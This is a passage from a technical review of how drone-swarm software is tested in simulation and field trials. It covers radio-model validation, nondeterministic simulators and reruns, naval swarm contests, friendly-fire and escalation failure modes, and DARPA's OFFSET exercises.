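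Small trials have the same weakness. Dey's team tested SynchroSim with two small ground robots in an area of about 2 by 2 metres and found no message loss. Radios that close together should lose almost nothing under any reasonable model, so the trial could not show which window length was right. *A Reliable and Low Latency Synchronizing Middleware for Co-simulation* (Dey, Walczak and colleagues, 2022) describes a later study with one drone and two ground robots. A new version of the team's software reduced message loss by 10% in simulation and 15% in reality, but these figures do not establish that the simulated and real loss rates were similar. The team also found longer delays with EMANE, another network emulator, so the choice of network software can affect the result.

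Running real network software in the simulation removes one source of error. Golmohammadi and colleagues did this with an open-source 5G system. A simulated robot followed another at an intended distance of 2 metres, using position updates ten times a second. Its average tracking error was 0.558 metres with a poor signal and 0.460 metres with a good one. The researchers set the signal quality themselves and transmitted no radio waves, so the test doesn't show whether a swarm would have a poor signal at a particular place.

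To validate a radio model for a swarm, engineers would need to record every message and the positions of all the drones during real flights, then simulate the same flights and compare the results. The comparison should cover the longest delays, the length of outages, and whether several links fail together, as well as the average loss, because losses with the same average can have different effects. For example, if each drone broadcasts ten times a second and 10% of messages fail, the failures might be scattered evenly or all occur in one six-second outage each minute. Scattered losses would hardly affect the flock in the DANCERS experiment, but a six-second outage would split it. The comparison should also use flights at a site that the engineers did not use to adjust the model.

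Terrain remains difficult to include. The obstacles in DANCERS cannot move during a run, and ns-3 accepts only rectangular boxes aligned with the map's axes, which makes hills, trees and passing vehicles hard to represent. The software released with ROS-NetSim reports only whether two drones have a clear line of sight, so a thin wall has the same effect as a large building unless engineers add more detail.

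The experiments described here also left out jamming, so they provide little evidence of how a swarm would behave near a jammer. A jammer can disrupt many links at once, and its effect depends on its location, power and timing. Raising the random loss rate would not reproduce this pattern.

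## Tests of whether a simulated failure can be repeated

In the MADER simulations, how often the drones collided depended partly on how quickly the computer passed messages between them. A simulation is nondeterministic if the same inputs can give different results. A failure that a search finds in such a simulation may not recur when engineers rerun the scenario to look for its cause.

### Why the same inputs can give different runs

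A swarm simulation usually runs many programs at once, including the flight physics, the simulated sensors and a copy of the control software for each drone. The operating system chooses which program uses a processor core next, and the choice depends on what else the computer is doing, so the order can vary between runs. Graphics processors split calculations among many small cores, which may also finish in a different order each time.

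The order matters even for a simple sum, because computers round their results. In standard double-precision arithmetic, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001, while 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) gives 0.6. *On Determinism of Game Engines used for Simulation-based Autonomous Vehicle Verification* (Chance, Ghobrial and colleagues, 2021) points out that rounding alone does not make a simulation nondeterministic, since the same sum in the same order always has the same error. But if the order changes, the result can differ slightly, and that difference can grow. In the two-drone standoff described earlier, a sideways offset grows about 2.5-fold every second. A difference of 10⁻¹⁵ metres would reach 10 centimetres in about 35 seconds, and its direction would determine which side the drones passed each other on.

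Simulators built on video-game software often use longer time steps when the computer is busy. Suppose two drones, each 0.6 metres across, fly straight at each other, each at 5 metres per second. They get 0.5 metres closer in a 0.05-second step and 2 metres closer in a 0.2-second step, so a simulator that checks for contact once per step can miss the collision with the longer step.

Some path planners also try random candidate paths, as the planner in the OFFSET swarm CCAST did. A planner that uses no random numbers can still choose different routes in different runs if how it breaks a tie between equally good routes depends on the order in which it found them.

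### Two messages at a doorway

The order of two messages can change a whole run. Suppose drone C has landed beside a doorway that fits one drone at a time and takes 5 seconds to fly through. Drones A and B arrive in the same time step and ask C for permission to enter, and C grants whichever request it reads first. A's battery is low, so A will land on the spot if it has to wait more than 3 seconds. If C reads B's request first, A will therefore land instead of flying through.

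In one run, the operating system runs A's program a few microseconds before B's. C reads A's request first, A flies through, and B follows 5 seconds later. The engineers change nothing, but in the next run B's program goes first. A waits for 3 seconds, then lands in front of the doorway and blocks it for every drone still outside. This failure is emergent because either drone would have got through alone, and it appears only when C reads B's request first.

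### How much repeated runs differ

Chance's team made an early measurement of this variation in CARLA, a car simulator that uses a video-game engine. They ran each of six short road-junction scenarios 1,000 times, using other programs to load the computer's processors by up to 95%. The table gives the largest standard deviation reached by a vehicle's or pedestrian's position across the runs, though individual runs could deviate by more.

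| Scenario | All results | Load of 75% or less, stopped at first collision |
|---|---|---|
| Two cars, no collision | 3 cm | 0.7 cm |
| Two cars collide | 31 cm | 0.98 cm |
| Two cars and a pedestrian, no collision | 7 cm | 0.05 cm |
| Two cars and a pedestrian, one car hits the pedestrian | 59 cm | Negligible |

The other two scenarios involved only pedestrians and hardly varied. Chance and colleagues set a tolerance of 1 centimetre so that the results could separate a collision from a near miss. The cars barely stayed within this tolerance, and only under the restrictions in the last column. CARLA was already using a fixed time step and waiting for its controlling program, so those two settings alone were not enough to meet the tolerance.

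Having to stop at the first collision seriously limits swarm research. About 5 seconds after one car hit the pedestrian, the position of the second car, which had not been involved, also began to vary widely between runs. If a swarm simulator behaves the same way, researchers cannot rely on a single run to show how many more drones a first collision would bring down. The limit on processor load is also inconvenient, because engineers searching many scenarios normally run as many simulations in parallel as the computer can handle.

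Large deviations can also be rare. In a preliminary test, 997 of 1,000 runs agreed almost perfectly and three differed by more than 10 centimetres. If about three runs in 1,000 deviate this much, a set of 100 runs has a 74% chance of containing no large deviations (0.997¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.74).

Later studies measured how often the variation changes a test's result. Osikowicz, McMinn and Shin, in *Simulation Nondeterminism and Its Impact on Flaky Tests for Autonomous Driving Systems*, ran 220 CARLA scenarios ten times each. In 96 of them (44%), the number of violations of at least one safety rule changed between runs. This includes scenarios in which the car failed every run but had, say, one collision in some and two in others, so the share that switched between pass and fail may be lower. In MetaDrive, a simpler simulator, the number of violations changed in only 3 of 1,000 scenarios. The driving software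 and scenarios also differed, so the gap is not due to the simulators alone.

Osikowicz and colleagues also compared the recorded sensor data and driving commands step by step. In CARLA, two runs of the same scenario always diverged, almost immediately in 217 of the 220 scenarios. The team therefore suspects that the way the simulator sets up a scenario causes the divergence. If so, fixing the set-up could remove much of the variation.

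The closest evidence for drones comes from *When Uncertainty Leads to Unsafety* (Khatiri, Mohammadi Amin and colleagues, 2025), which simulated one drone avoiding fixed obstacles and flew each test nine times. It used PX4 and Gazebo, the same autopilot and simulator as the DANCERS experiment. In borderline cases, the drone passed the same test in some flights and failed it in others, or took different routes around the obstacles. Because each flight had only one drone, the results do not show how much the order of messages between drones would add to this variation.

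### How many reruns a failure needs

The earlier formula for clean runs, (1 − p)^N, also gives the number of reruns needed to see a failure again. If the failure recurs in 5% of runs, the chance of missing it in every rerun is 5.1% after 58 reruns and 4.8% after 59, so engineers need 59 for at least a 95% chance of seeing it again. The table shows the number of reruns for other rates and the time they take at five minutes each.

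| Chance of recurring in each rerun | Reruns for a 95% chance of seeing it again | Time at 5 minutes per run |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5 | 25 minutes |
| 20% | 14 | 1 hour 10 minutes |
| 10% | 29 | 2 hours 25 minutes |
| 5% | 59 | 4 hours 55 minutes |
| 1% | 299 | 24 hours 55 minutes |

Osikowicz and colleagues recommend running at least 30 scenarios ten times each before a main experiment. That is enough to show that a simulator varies a lot, but a failure that occurs in 5% of a scenario's runs has a 60% chance of not appearing in ten runs.

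The calculation assumes that the reruns are independent and that the failure rate stays the same. *Assurances in Software Testing* (2018) distinguishes tests that meet these conditions from tests whose results depend on what ran before. Simulator runs can violate these conditions. In *Efficient and Effective Generation of Test Cases for Pedestrian Detection* (2021), which tested the Apollo driving software, many failures were not fully reproducible, and the simulator slowed down over a large number of tests. If a failure occurs only on a slow, busy computer, 59 reruns on an idle one may never reproduce it. Engineers should therefore restart the simulator before each rerun and match the original load.

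### What this does to debugging

Engineers often look for a failure's cause by simplifying the scenario. In delta debugging, a program removes part of the input, reruns the test, and keeps the shorter version if the failure still occurs. If a failure recurs only 5% of the time, a single rerun would usually pass even if the removed part was irrelevant, and the program would wrongly treat that part as the cause.

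In *Delta Debugging for Cyber-Physical Systems with Flaky Test Executions*, Valle, Ali and Arrieta (2026) replaced the single rerun with repeated reruns and a statistical comparison. Because repeating every test is slow, their faster versions try several removals first and do the full comparison only when necessary. They tested the method on software that assigns lifts to passengers and on a wheeled robot in Gazebo. The shortened inputs often reproduced the failure more reliably than the originals because they left out events that added random variation. Engineers could try removing drones, obstacles or the early part of a mission from a swarm simulation in the same way.

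### Searches that trust a single run

If a search runs each scenario only once, chance variation between runs can also make it keep the wrong scenario. Suppose the smallest distance between drones averages 3.0 metres in one scenario and 2.8 metres in an altered version, with a standard deviation of 0.5 metres between runs of each. A fuzzer should keep the altered version, where the drones come closer together, but if it runs each version once, it will choose the original 39% of the time. Averaging ten runs of each reduces this to 19% but requires ten times as many runs.

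A search that runs each scenario only once may report misleading failures. If 1,000 scenarios each have a 1% chance of ending in a collision, running each one once will produce about ten collisions. The scenarios that fail are no more dangerous than the rest, and each will probably pass when engineers rerun it.

*Evaluating the Impact of Flaky Simulators on Testing Autonomous Driving Systems* (Amini, Naseri and Nejati, 2023) measured how simulators that give inconsistent results affect random searches, using five combinations of car simulator and driving software. Between 4% and 68% of the tests gave notably different scores when repeated, and between 1% and 74% switched between pass and fail. Searches that ran each test several times and kept the worst score found between 12 and 888 more failures than searches that ran each test once.

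Part of that increase is expected, since each test had more chances to fail. Keeping the worst score also makes the search more likely to select errors in the simulator. In one example from Amini and colleagues, a car that had driven normally in another run left the road for no apparent reason, crossed a car park and hit a building. A search that keeps the worst of ten runs would rank this scenario highly, so engineers need to check that the recorded movement is physically plausible.

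Checking a predicted failure only once in a more detailed simulator can also miss failures that occur in only some runs. *Pseudo-Random UAV Test Generation Using Low-Fidelity Path Simulator* (Shrinah and Eder, 2025) searches for dangerous drone flights with a simplified simulator about ten times as fast as the full PX4 one, then checks the predicted failures in the full version. If a failure occurs in only 5% of the detailed runs, a single check would reject it 95% of the time.

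### Claims that a fix worked

One successful rerun is weak evidence that a fix works. If a failure recurs 5% of the time, the old software would also pass a single rerun 95% of the time and ten in a row 60% of the time. After 59 clean runs, engineers can be fairly confident that the fix has lowered the rate, but not that it has removed the failure. They would need about 900 runs of each version to have an 80% chance of detecting a smaller improvement, such as a fall from 5% to 2.5%.

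Engineers should also run the old and new software under the same conditions. EuroSTAR, which organises software-testing conferences, describes a set of ordinary software tests that gave inconsistent results 0.8% of the time in automatic runs and 3.5% in interactive debugging. An engineer who tested the old software in one setting and the new software in the other could see a fourfold change that the fix did not cause. Even adding one line of logging code can shift the timing enough to hide a failure such as the one at the doorway.

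### Remedies and their costs

The easiest remedy is to fix the time step and the random seed, the number that determines a program's sequence of random numbers. Each drone should have its own sequence. If all the drones share one, a change in the order of execution can give one drone the number that another would have received. Fixing the seed and time step does not control the order of execution. Chance and colleagues reduced the variation at 75% load by giving the simulator priority over other programs, but some variation remained.

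In lockstep execution, every program finishes its current step before any program starts the next, and the simulator delivers messages in a fixed order. Lockstep can work very well, as the exact agreement of the seeded DANCERS runs shows. It slows the simulation, however, because every step takes as long as the slowest program. If nine drones need 2 milliseconds for a step and the tenth needs 20, the step takes 20 milliseconds. The control software must also follow the simulated clock instead of the computer's own. Osikowicz and colleagues write that mistakes in a lockstep mode can reintroduce variation, and they mention a known fault in how CARLA detects collisions.

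A record-and-replay tool stores the events that made a run unique, such as the points at which the operating system switched between programs, and reproduces them exactly. Mozilla developed one such tool, rr, to catch software failures that occur only occasionally. It runs everything on a single processor core to control the order of execution, so a simulation that keeps ten cores busy could take about ten times as long. The slowdown also changes the timing, so the failure may not occur during recording. A recording contains only what the old software did, so engineers cannot use it to test a fix that changes the drones' behaviour.

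Researchers can use aligned logs to explain a run, but not to reproduce it. In *SwarmBox* (Lee, Lee and Kim, 2026), each drone keeps its own log, and after the flight a program places all the logs on one timeline. Lee's team injected message delays of 5 to 25 milliseconds into a simulated formation of nine drones, and the program measured the delays to within 0.9 milliseconds. When the team dropped 10% to 50% of the messages, the program estimated the loss rate to within 2 percentage points. The flight controllers' logs contained no information about message delays or losses between drones.

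SwarmBox used 1.5% of each drone's computing power and 35 kilobytes per second of network capacity. That is low enough to record every run, which matters when a failure may not recur. A timing error of almost a millisecond is too large to show which of two messages came first if they were microseconds apart. At the doorway, engineers would instead need C's own record of the order in which it read the requests.

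If none of these methods makes the failure repeatable, engineers can report it as a probability. For example, 3 failures in 59 reruns give an estimate of 5%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 1% to 14%. Such an estimate takes many runs, but engineers may not need to repeat every test. Amini and colleagues trained programs to predict from a single run which tests would give inconsistent results. The programs' F1 scores, which reflect both missed cases and false alarms, were between 82% and 96%.

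### Should a swarm simulator be deterministic?

With a deterministic simulator, engineers can replay a failure, trace its cause and compare two versions of the software under the same conditions. But real swarms vary, and a simulator that always delivers A's message before B's would never show the blocked doorway, however many times engineers ran it. Discarding inconsistent tests can also hide failures. *Machine Learning-based Test Selection for Simulation-based Testing of Self-driving Cars Software* (2022) discarded the 1–5% of its car tests that were inconsistent. This gave cleaner data, but in a search for failures, those tests may be the ones closest to the boundary between safe and unsafe.

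Khatiri's team did the opposite and searched for inconsistency. Their program measured how far the nine flight paths in each test spread around their average. Tests with a large enough spread scored better, so the search moved towards obstacle layouts in which the drone behaved unpredictably. These tests showed more signs of hesitation and erratic steering. Across two datasets, 64–89% of the unsafe situations followed erratic steering commands. Variation between runs can therefore help locate danger, although a search that relies on it would miss failures that happen the same way every time.

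But accidental variation in a simulator is a poor substitute for variation in flight, because it depends on the computer's load and operating system, which have little to do with wind or radio interference. If the doorway failure occurs in 5% of simulated runs, this may only mean the operating system runs B's program first 5% of the time. The rate on real drones, each with its own computer and radio, could be very different.

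The best approach is to remove accidental variation, then add realistic variation on purpose. Osikowicz and colleagues recommend controlling deliberate randomness with recorded seeds. A swarm simulator could run in lockstep and use a seed to choose message delays, sensor errors and the order of simultaneous messages. Each new seed would give a different run, and engineers could replay any failure by reusing its seed. They should base the delays on measurements from real flights, such as those of Kondo and colleagues.

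A failure that repeats in every run may still come from an error in the simulator. *Simulator Ensembles for Trustworthy Autonomous Driving Systems Testing* (2025) describes a lane-keeping program that failed on a 70-metre road in two simulators but passed on the same road in a third. Testing in a second simulator can expose such disagreements, but it cannot show which result is right.

Control over message order also makes some fixes much easier to check. Suppose the engineers change C's rule so that the drone with less battery goes first. They can then test the encounter with two runs, one for each order of the requests, instead of 59 runs that leave the order to chance. But if ten drones asked C for permission at once, their requests could arrive in 3,628,800 different orders, and the engineers would have to test a sample of them.

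## Naval swarm-versus-swarm trials and unintended engagements

Even in live flights, engineers have to simulate anything too dangerous to do for real, such as attacks. Researchers from the US Naval Postgraduate School (NPS) in Monterey, California, flew real aircraft against each other while a computer determined which simulated shots hit. Engineers learned a lot from these trials about launching, connecting and coordinating dozens of aircraft, but almost nothing about unintended engagements, because every drone received the positions of friends and opponents from GPS and did not have to tell them apart.

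### A simulation with perfect recognition

In *UAV Swarm Tactics*, a master's thesis at NPS, Gaertner (2013) simulated two swarms of 50 drones in an airspace 10 kilometres square and 4 kilometres high. Each swarm had to protect its own base and destroy the other's. Each drone followed a small set of rules for moving, searching, sharing information and choosing opponents, with no central controller.

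Gaertner varied 12 factors, including the starting positions and the number of drones that a swarm could assign to one opponent. Two settings per factor would already give 2¹², or 4,096, combinations, and most factors had more than two. Gaertner therefore used a statistical design to choose a manageable subset, then a regression to estimate how much each factor influenced the outcome. This is an efficient way to learn what usually decides a battle, but the program recorded which side won and how many drones survived, and such totals can hide rare failures.

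The model also ruled out mistaken attacks by assuming that every drone correctly recognised friends and opponents. Communication, reconnaissance and shooting worked perfectly within fixed ranges. Gaertner stated these assumptions and made them partly to save computing time. A second, purely mathematical model gave similar results, which Gaertner took as reasonable verification. But both models describe fights only between opposing drones, so their agreement does not show how often drones would attack their own side.

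### From one swarm to two

The school's swarm laboratory then flew more real aircraft at once. Stewart (2015), in *ARSENL Breaks Previous Records, Flies 20 Autonomous UAVs*, reported a flight of 20 in June 2015, and the laboratory flew 50 on 27 August, both times without an opponent.

According to Airforce Technology, NPS originally intended to fly 50 drones against 50 in 2015, partly to prove that the drones could tell friend from foe. The team considered cameras that would recognise a rival's shape or markings, and transponders like those on crewed aircraft. The first stages were to be a simple game of tag based on GPS positions, and the opposed flights of the next two years did not get beyond that.

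In November 2016 the Naval Postgraduate School tested ten drones against ten to prepare for a form of capture the flag. On 9 February 2017 the school flew against the Georgia Tech Research Institute at Camp Roberts, a National Guard base in California. Georgia Tech's *Swarms of Autonomous Aerial Vehicles Test New Dogfighting Skills* describes two teams with identical foam aircraft but separately written software. Two aircraft had technical problems at launch, which left ten against eight. The swarms flew three sorties, and safety pilots stood by to take control of any aircraft.

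Route Fifty's *Teaching drones to dogfight* (2017) reports that during the fight, a computer on the ground tracked all the aircraft by GPS and sent their locations to the drones. A drone in position to attack could "declare" a shot. A model then calculated the probability of a hit, and any aircraft that was hit left the field. Don Davis of Georgia Tech said the goal was to evaluate "tactics rather than sensors".

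Published accounts differ on who won. The Naval Postgraduate School (NPS) reported one win, one tie and one loss for its own team. In Defense Daily, a Navy official said the NPS swarm was declared the winner, while Davis told Route Fifty that it was a draw. Davis added that the teams had deliberately matched simple tactics against stronger ones, so the score would not measure either swarm's quality.

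His claim that the flights agreed well with Georgia Tech's simulations matters more for testing. The institute first tries its software in a simulator that runs 30 times faster than real time, then on the aircraft's own computers in a detailed simulation, and finally in flight. Neither Georgia Tech nor Route Fifty published figures for the comparison. Three sorties could easily miss a failure, since even one that occurred in 60% of sorties would have a 6% chance of never appearing (0.4³ ≈ 0.06). The agreement supports the simulation of flight and coordination, but not of target recognition.

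### The Arbiter

The Naval Postgraduate School wrote a referee program, the Arbiter, for contests between swarms. The school's *Service Academy Swarm Challenge repositories* list it among the software for the student contest that followed. The Arbiter works with real aircraft and with software-in-the-loop simulation, so engineers can judge both by the same rules.

The Arbiter calculates what each drone's simulated sensors would detect, evaluates attacks between the swarms, keeps score and enforces the rules. Suppose a drone declares a shot at an opponent 80 metres away, using a simulated weapon that reaches 100 metres and hits half the time. A referee program checks the distance, draws a random number between 0 and 1, and removes the opponent if the number is below 0.5. The Arbiter does not prevent collisions, so each aircraft needs its own software to avoid other aircraft and the ground.

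A sensor model could include mistaken identity, for example by reporting one friendly vehicle in 100 as an opponent. The published summary of the Arbiter mentions no such errors, and descriptions of the contests suggest it had none. In Georgia Tech's *Student Teams Compete in Service Academies Swarm Challenge*, the organisers acknowledge that every vehicle had information about all the others, which it would not have in real combat.

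### From four aircraft to sixty

The student contest took place at Camp Roberts in April 2017. DARPA's *Service Academies Swarm Challenge Pushes the Boundaries of Autonomous Swarm Capabilities* (2017) describes three matches between teams from the US Army, Navy and Air Force academies. Each side flew both fixed-wing drones and quadcopters inside a cube of airspace 500 metres wide. Teams scored by hitting opposing drones with simulated weapons, landing on the other side's flag, and launching many drones quickly and keeping them aloft.

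Before the event, no team had flown more than four aircraft at once. On the first day each side flew 20. Two days later, 60 drones were in the air, with 25 competing against 25 and ten circling in reserve.

The students had seen swarms this large only in simulation. *Zero to Swarm* (Brick, Lanham and colleagues, 2018) describes about nine months of preparation at the academies, including a series of virtual matches. The teams used SCRIMMAGE, a Georgia Tech simulator that includes the aircraft's control software and can handle thousands of vehicles, so students could watch full-sized swarms interact, which they could not have done in a test with four aircraft. Davis said his biggest surprise at the live event was how well the swarms operated. This is encouraging evidence that simulated practice can carry over from small flights to large ones, although it comes from an organiser and only three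 matches.

Launching was harder to practise on a computer. The teams could spend at most about 30 seconds on each aircraft. At that pace, a crew launching one at a time would need 15 minutes, or half a round, to launch 30 aircraft. DARPA attributed the result of the first match to the Air Force team's faster launches. Gaertner's simulation began with all the drones already in the air.

DARPA reported that the large number of aircraft in the final also pushed the radio network to its limits and made it harder for both teams to send commands. If each aircraft sent ten messages a second, as in the earlier radio example, four aircraft would send 40 a second and 60 would send 600. Two months before the final, an NPS engineer had seen no significant technical difference between flying ten against ten and 50 against 50. The strain on the network with 60 aircraft is a reason to doubt that, even though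 NPS had already flown a single swarm of 50.

Slow commands can also contribute to an unintended engagement. If operators realise they have ordered an attack on the wrong object and cancel it, the drones that miss the cancellation will carry on, though in the contest the worst outcome was a lost point.

### Why these trials could not reveal friendly fire

Across the three matches, the teams scored 80 hits on opposing drones, but this count cannot be used to estimate the risk of hits on teammates. The scoring rules defined a hit as one on an opponent, and a drone with correct information about every other aircraft would not be expected to fire at a teammate. More matches under these rules would not have helped. If the system could also have produced hits on teammates and none had occurred, the 3/N rule would have put an upper bound of about 4% on their share of all hits, assuming that the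 hits were independent.

A 2026 simulation from NPS makes the same omission. In the battle model of *Scaling and Trade-offs in Multi-agent Autonomous Systems*, a drone's chance of surviving a short time step Δt is

P = ∏ (1 − φ·Δt)

where φ is the rate at which one opposing drone would destroy it, and the product runs over all surviving opponents. Teammates do not appear in the product. The paper also leaves validation against real hardware to future research.

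The formula could easily include teammates, but realistic numbers for them would be hard to choose. Suppose a drone has five teammates in range, and each destroys anything it takes for an opponent at a rate of 0.1 per second. Each mistakes the drone for an opponent 1% of the time. If the mistakes come and go, the combined rate is 5 × 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.005 per second, and the drone has a 26% chance of being shot down within a minute. If each teammate instead identifies the drone once and never updates that identification, the chance is about 5%. To predict friendly fire, engineers therefore need to know how long mistakes last as well as how often they occur.

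Later US Navy tests of uncrewed boats had more basic problems. Reuters reported in August 2025 that an autonomous boat had stalled during a test off California the previous month. While officials worked on a software fault, an autonomous boat from another manufacturer ran into it and vaulted over its deck. The accident may not have involved any coordination between the boats, since a stalled boat endangers any vessel whose software fails to avoid it. It also didn't involve weapons, so it shows only that collision avoidance between separately built systems can still fail at sea.

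### How drones lose track of who is who

Interaction between systems has already partly caused an unintended engagement. In April 2003 a US Patriot missile battery in Iraq shot down a US Navy F/A-18 fighter and killed the pilot. In *Army of None* (2018), the defence analyst Paul Scharre writes that the crew saw a track of a missile that did not exist, probably because their radar and that of another Patriot battery interfered with each other. People decided to fire, but a drone swarm could act on false tracks in the same way.

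A drone can fail to recognise a teammate if its record of the teammate's position is out of date. Suppose its software accepts an aircraft as a friend only if it is within 30 metres of a position that a teammate has reported. If a teammate is flying at 15 metres per second and its last message is 2.8 seconds old, the longest delay in the outdoor flights of Phillips and colleagues, it is 42 metres from its reported position and fails the check. The software can estimate the teammate's current position, but the estimate will be wrong if the teammate has turned. Abstracts of theses from the same NPS laboratory, collected by CORE, describe swarm communications as inherently lossy and noisy, so old positions are a normal condition to test.

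Position errors can make one target appear as two. Suppose two drones observe the same vehicle, but GPS errors put their sightings 20 metres apart. Software that merges sightings only within 15 metres will create two tracks and may send a drone to each. After the first drone has attacked the vehicle, the second still has a target on its list and may select whatever else is near that spot. A merging distance of 25 metres would combine the two sightings, but it would also combine a friend and an opponent 20 metres apart. No fixed distance prevents both errors, so a test needs to include both situations. Conflicting task claims, like those after the lost bid, could also send two drones to one target even when the tracks are correct.

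Tracking software can also swap the identities of two aircraft as they pass each other. Suppose a friend and an opponent, 30 metres apart horizontally and 5 metres vertically, fly towards each other at 20 metres per second each. A third drone observes them once a second and matches each new sighting to the nearest old one. After a second, the friend is 20 metres from its old position, but the opponent is only 11 metres from it, so the software swaps their labels. Ten sightings a second would prevent this, because each aircraft would move only 2 metres between sightings and the two would never be less than 5 metres apart. Software that predicts each aircraft's path would also avoid this swap, though sharp turns between sightings could still confuse it.

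### One wrong label, five confirmations

In the earlier bus example, a swarm mistook copies of one wrong label for independent sightings. Suppose five drones make the same mistake while searching an area where one object in 100 is a real target. Their recognition software labels 90% of real targets and 10% of all other objects as hostile. Drone 1 wrongly labels a civilian survey drone as hostile and broadcasts the label. The other four, which have not seen the object, add the label to their maps and rebroadcast it.

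Before any sighting, the odds that an object is a real target are 1 to 99. Each independent hostile label multiplies the odds by 0.9/0.1, or 9. The table shows the probability the software computes if it treats every broadcast as a separate sighting.

| Labels counted | Computed probability that the object is a real target |
|---|---|
| 1 | 8% |
| 2 | 45% |
| 3 | 88% |
| 4 | 98.5% |
| 5 | 99.8% |

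If the swarm needs 95% confidence before it attacks, four copies are enough, even though the correct confidence is still 8% because only one drone has looked. Five independent sightings would all mislabel a harmless object once in 100,000 cases (0.1⁵). With copying, all five reports are wrong whenever drone 1 makes a mistake, which is once in ten cases. The designers would therefore underestimate the error rate by a factor of 10,000.

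The error can persist after one drone corrects it. For example, drone 1 might fly closer, recognise the survey drone and withdraw the label, but its message might reach only drones 2 and 3. Drones 4 and 5 would keep broadcasting the old label, and the other three might mistake it for a new report and adopt it again.

Designers can attach the original observer and time to every label. The software then counts all five copies as one sighting, and if drone 1 withdraws the label, the withdrawal cancels every copy it reaches, whichever drone sent that copy. This does not help if all the drones' software makes the same mistake. Suppose the software misidentifies one harmless object in 100 as hostile from every angle. Five drones that inspect such an object separately will all label it hostile, and their records will correctly show five sightings.

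A test needs to track the true situation separately from what each drone believes. The Arbiter was well suited to this because it already supplied the drones' simulated sensor data. Engineers could have used it to give one drone a wrong label, delay a position or split one target into two, and then counted how many other drones adopted the error. The aircraft would have flown for real but the shots would have been simulated, so nobody would have been at risk. The Arbiter would also have had to record hits on teammates and bystanders.

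A useful failure score for a simulation search would be the highest probability that any drone assigns to a false target. In the example, this probability rises from 8% to 45% and then 88% before the swarm attacks, so the search could move towards a failure by favouring scenarios that raise it.

### Unplanned escalation between swarms

Scharre also argues that opposing autonomous systems could react to each other faster than people can intervene, and so start or widen a fight neither side wanted. He compares this with the "flash crash" of 6 May 2010, when US share prices plunged and largely recovered within about half an hour while automated trading programs reacted to one another. No common authority can stop the drones of two hostile states the way a stock exchange can halt trading. The two sides also keep their software secret, so neither can test its system against the other's.

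Suppose two swarms patrol opposite sides of a border. Each has a rule to keep one more drone at the border than the other side has there, and each needs five seconds to respond. A gust pushes one drone towards the border. The other side sends two, the first side raises its number to three, and after a minute and 12 responses, 13 drones face 12. An operator who needs a minute to understand the first alert would find all 25 drones already there. Neither rule includes an attack. Either swarm, tested against a passive intruder, would send two drones and stop, so the build-up is an emergent failure of the two swarms together.

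Designers could prevent such a spiral with simple limits, provided both sides have them. If each swarm may send at most three drones without human approval, the build-up stops at three on each side. But a commander who fears a surprise attack has a reason to set the limit high. Even then, unlike trades, drones take time to fly anywhere, and each force has a limited number of them.

The evidence on how people respond is mixed. In a wargame that RAND researchers described in *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020), the speed of autonomous systems led to inadvertent escalation. Erik Lin-Greenberg, in *Wargame of Drones* (2022), found that players retaliated less after losing a drone than after losing a crewed aircraft. Similarly, in June 2019, President Trump called off a retaliatory strike after Iran shot down a US surveillance drone. He said the expected deaths would have been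 disproportionate to the loss of an uncrewed aircraft. These findings conflict less than they seem to, because Lin-Greenberg's players and the president had time to decide, whereas Scharre is concerned with exchanges that end before people have time to decide.

The 2017 flights at Camp Roberts brought together two swarms with separately written software, the situation that worries Scharre. But both swarms took off with orders to fight, inside a fixed airspace, with a referee and safety pilots, so the flights could not show whether two swarms ordered to hold their fire would have started a fight by themselves. Simulation could look for such cases by starting both sides at peace and scoring failure by the number of drones committed at the border. Co-evolved opponents could stand in for a rival's secret software, although they would react only in ways their own training had produced.

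## DARPA OFFSET field exercises compared with their simulations

Georgia Tech's engineers said their flights against the naval swarm agreed well with simulation, but they published no figures. A team in DARPA's OFFSET programme published figures that cover only one shift of one exercise. OFFSET, short for OFFensive Swarm-Enabled Tactics, began in 2017 and held its final field exercise in November 2021.

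### Two swarms and six exercises

DARPA's OFFSET programme aimed to let small infantry units use 250 or more small aircraft and ground robots in cities, according to a synopsis from the Pentagon's test office (DOT&E, *OFFSET*, 2023). DARPA paid two companies to build complete swarms. Northrop Grumman built RISE, and Raytheon BBN built CCAST. In both, one person orders a tactic, such as surveying a building, and software chooses the vehicles. Each vehicle then finds its own way there.

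The programme's manager, Timothy Chung, had earlier worked on the Naval Postgraduate School's flight of 50 drones. Chung (2021), in *OFFensive Swarm-Enabled Tactics (OFFSET)*, set out a plan for the swarms to grow in three stages, from 50 vehicles to 100 and then 250. Missions would grow from under half an hour to between four and six hours. Taranta, Goeckner and colleagues (2023), in *From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation*, list what the Northrop Grumman team tested at each exercise:

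| Exercise | Date | Site | Main purpose for RISE |
|---|---|---|---|
| FX-0 | March 2018 | New York (indoors) | Robot software |
| FX-1 | October 2018 | Camp Roberts, California | Controlling several vehicles together |
| FX-2 | June 2019 | Fort Benning, Georgia | Simple scouting |
| FX-3 | December 2019 | Camp Shelby, Mississippi | Large-scale networking |
| FX-4 | August 2020 | Joint Base Lewis-McChord, Washington | Better tactics |
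| FX-6 | November 2021 | Fort Campbell, Tennessee | Full-scale test |

The date of FX-4 comes from Chung's schedule, while Taranta's team put it in June. The pandemic prevented FX-5.

As in the naval trials, real vehicles took part in simulated combat. Organisers placed printed codes around each training town to stand for enemies, bombs, medics and harmless objects, and a vehicle identified an object by reading its code. Small Bluetooth transmitters could disable a vehicle that came too close to a simulated bomb. Reading a printed code is much easier than telling a soldier from a civilian, so the exercises provide little evidence about unintended engagements.

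The field exercises also can't be used to estimate a failure rate. DARPA (2019) quoted Chung as saying that the pace of the exercises required the teams to take risks. DARPA's *Teams Demonstrate Swarm Tactics in Fourth Major OFFSET Field Experiment* (2020) describes how organisers analysed each run and the teams then changed their strategies for the next. This is a good way to improve a swarm quickly, but it means the runs were not repeats of one test.

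At Fort Campbell the two companies operated their swarms together, with more than 300 vehicles in all, according to DARPA's *OFFSET Swarms Take Flight in Final Field Experiment* (2021). Neither swarm reached 250 alone. A single RISE operator controlled 174 vehicles at once, 84 in the air and 90 on the ground, and CCAST's entire fleet had 183 vehicles.

### What each level of simulation could reveal

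Chung's briefing describes three levels of simulator. The most detailed includes full sensor models and the physics of every rotor. The middle level simulates only cameras and approximates collisions. The simplest uses simplified sensors and agents, and can handle hundreds of vehicles.

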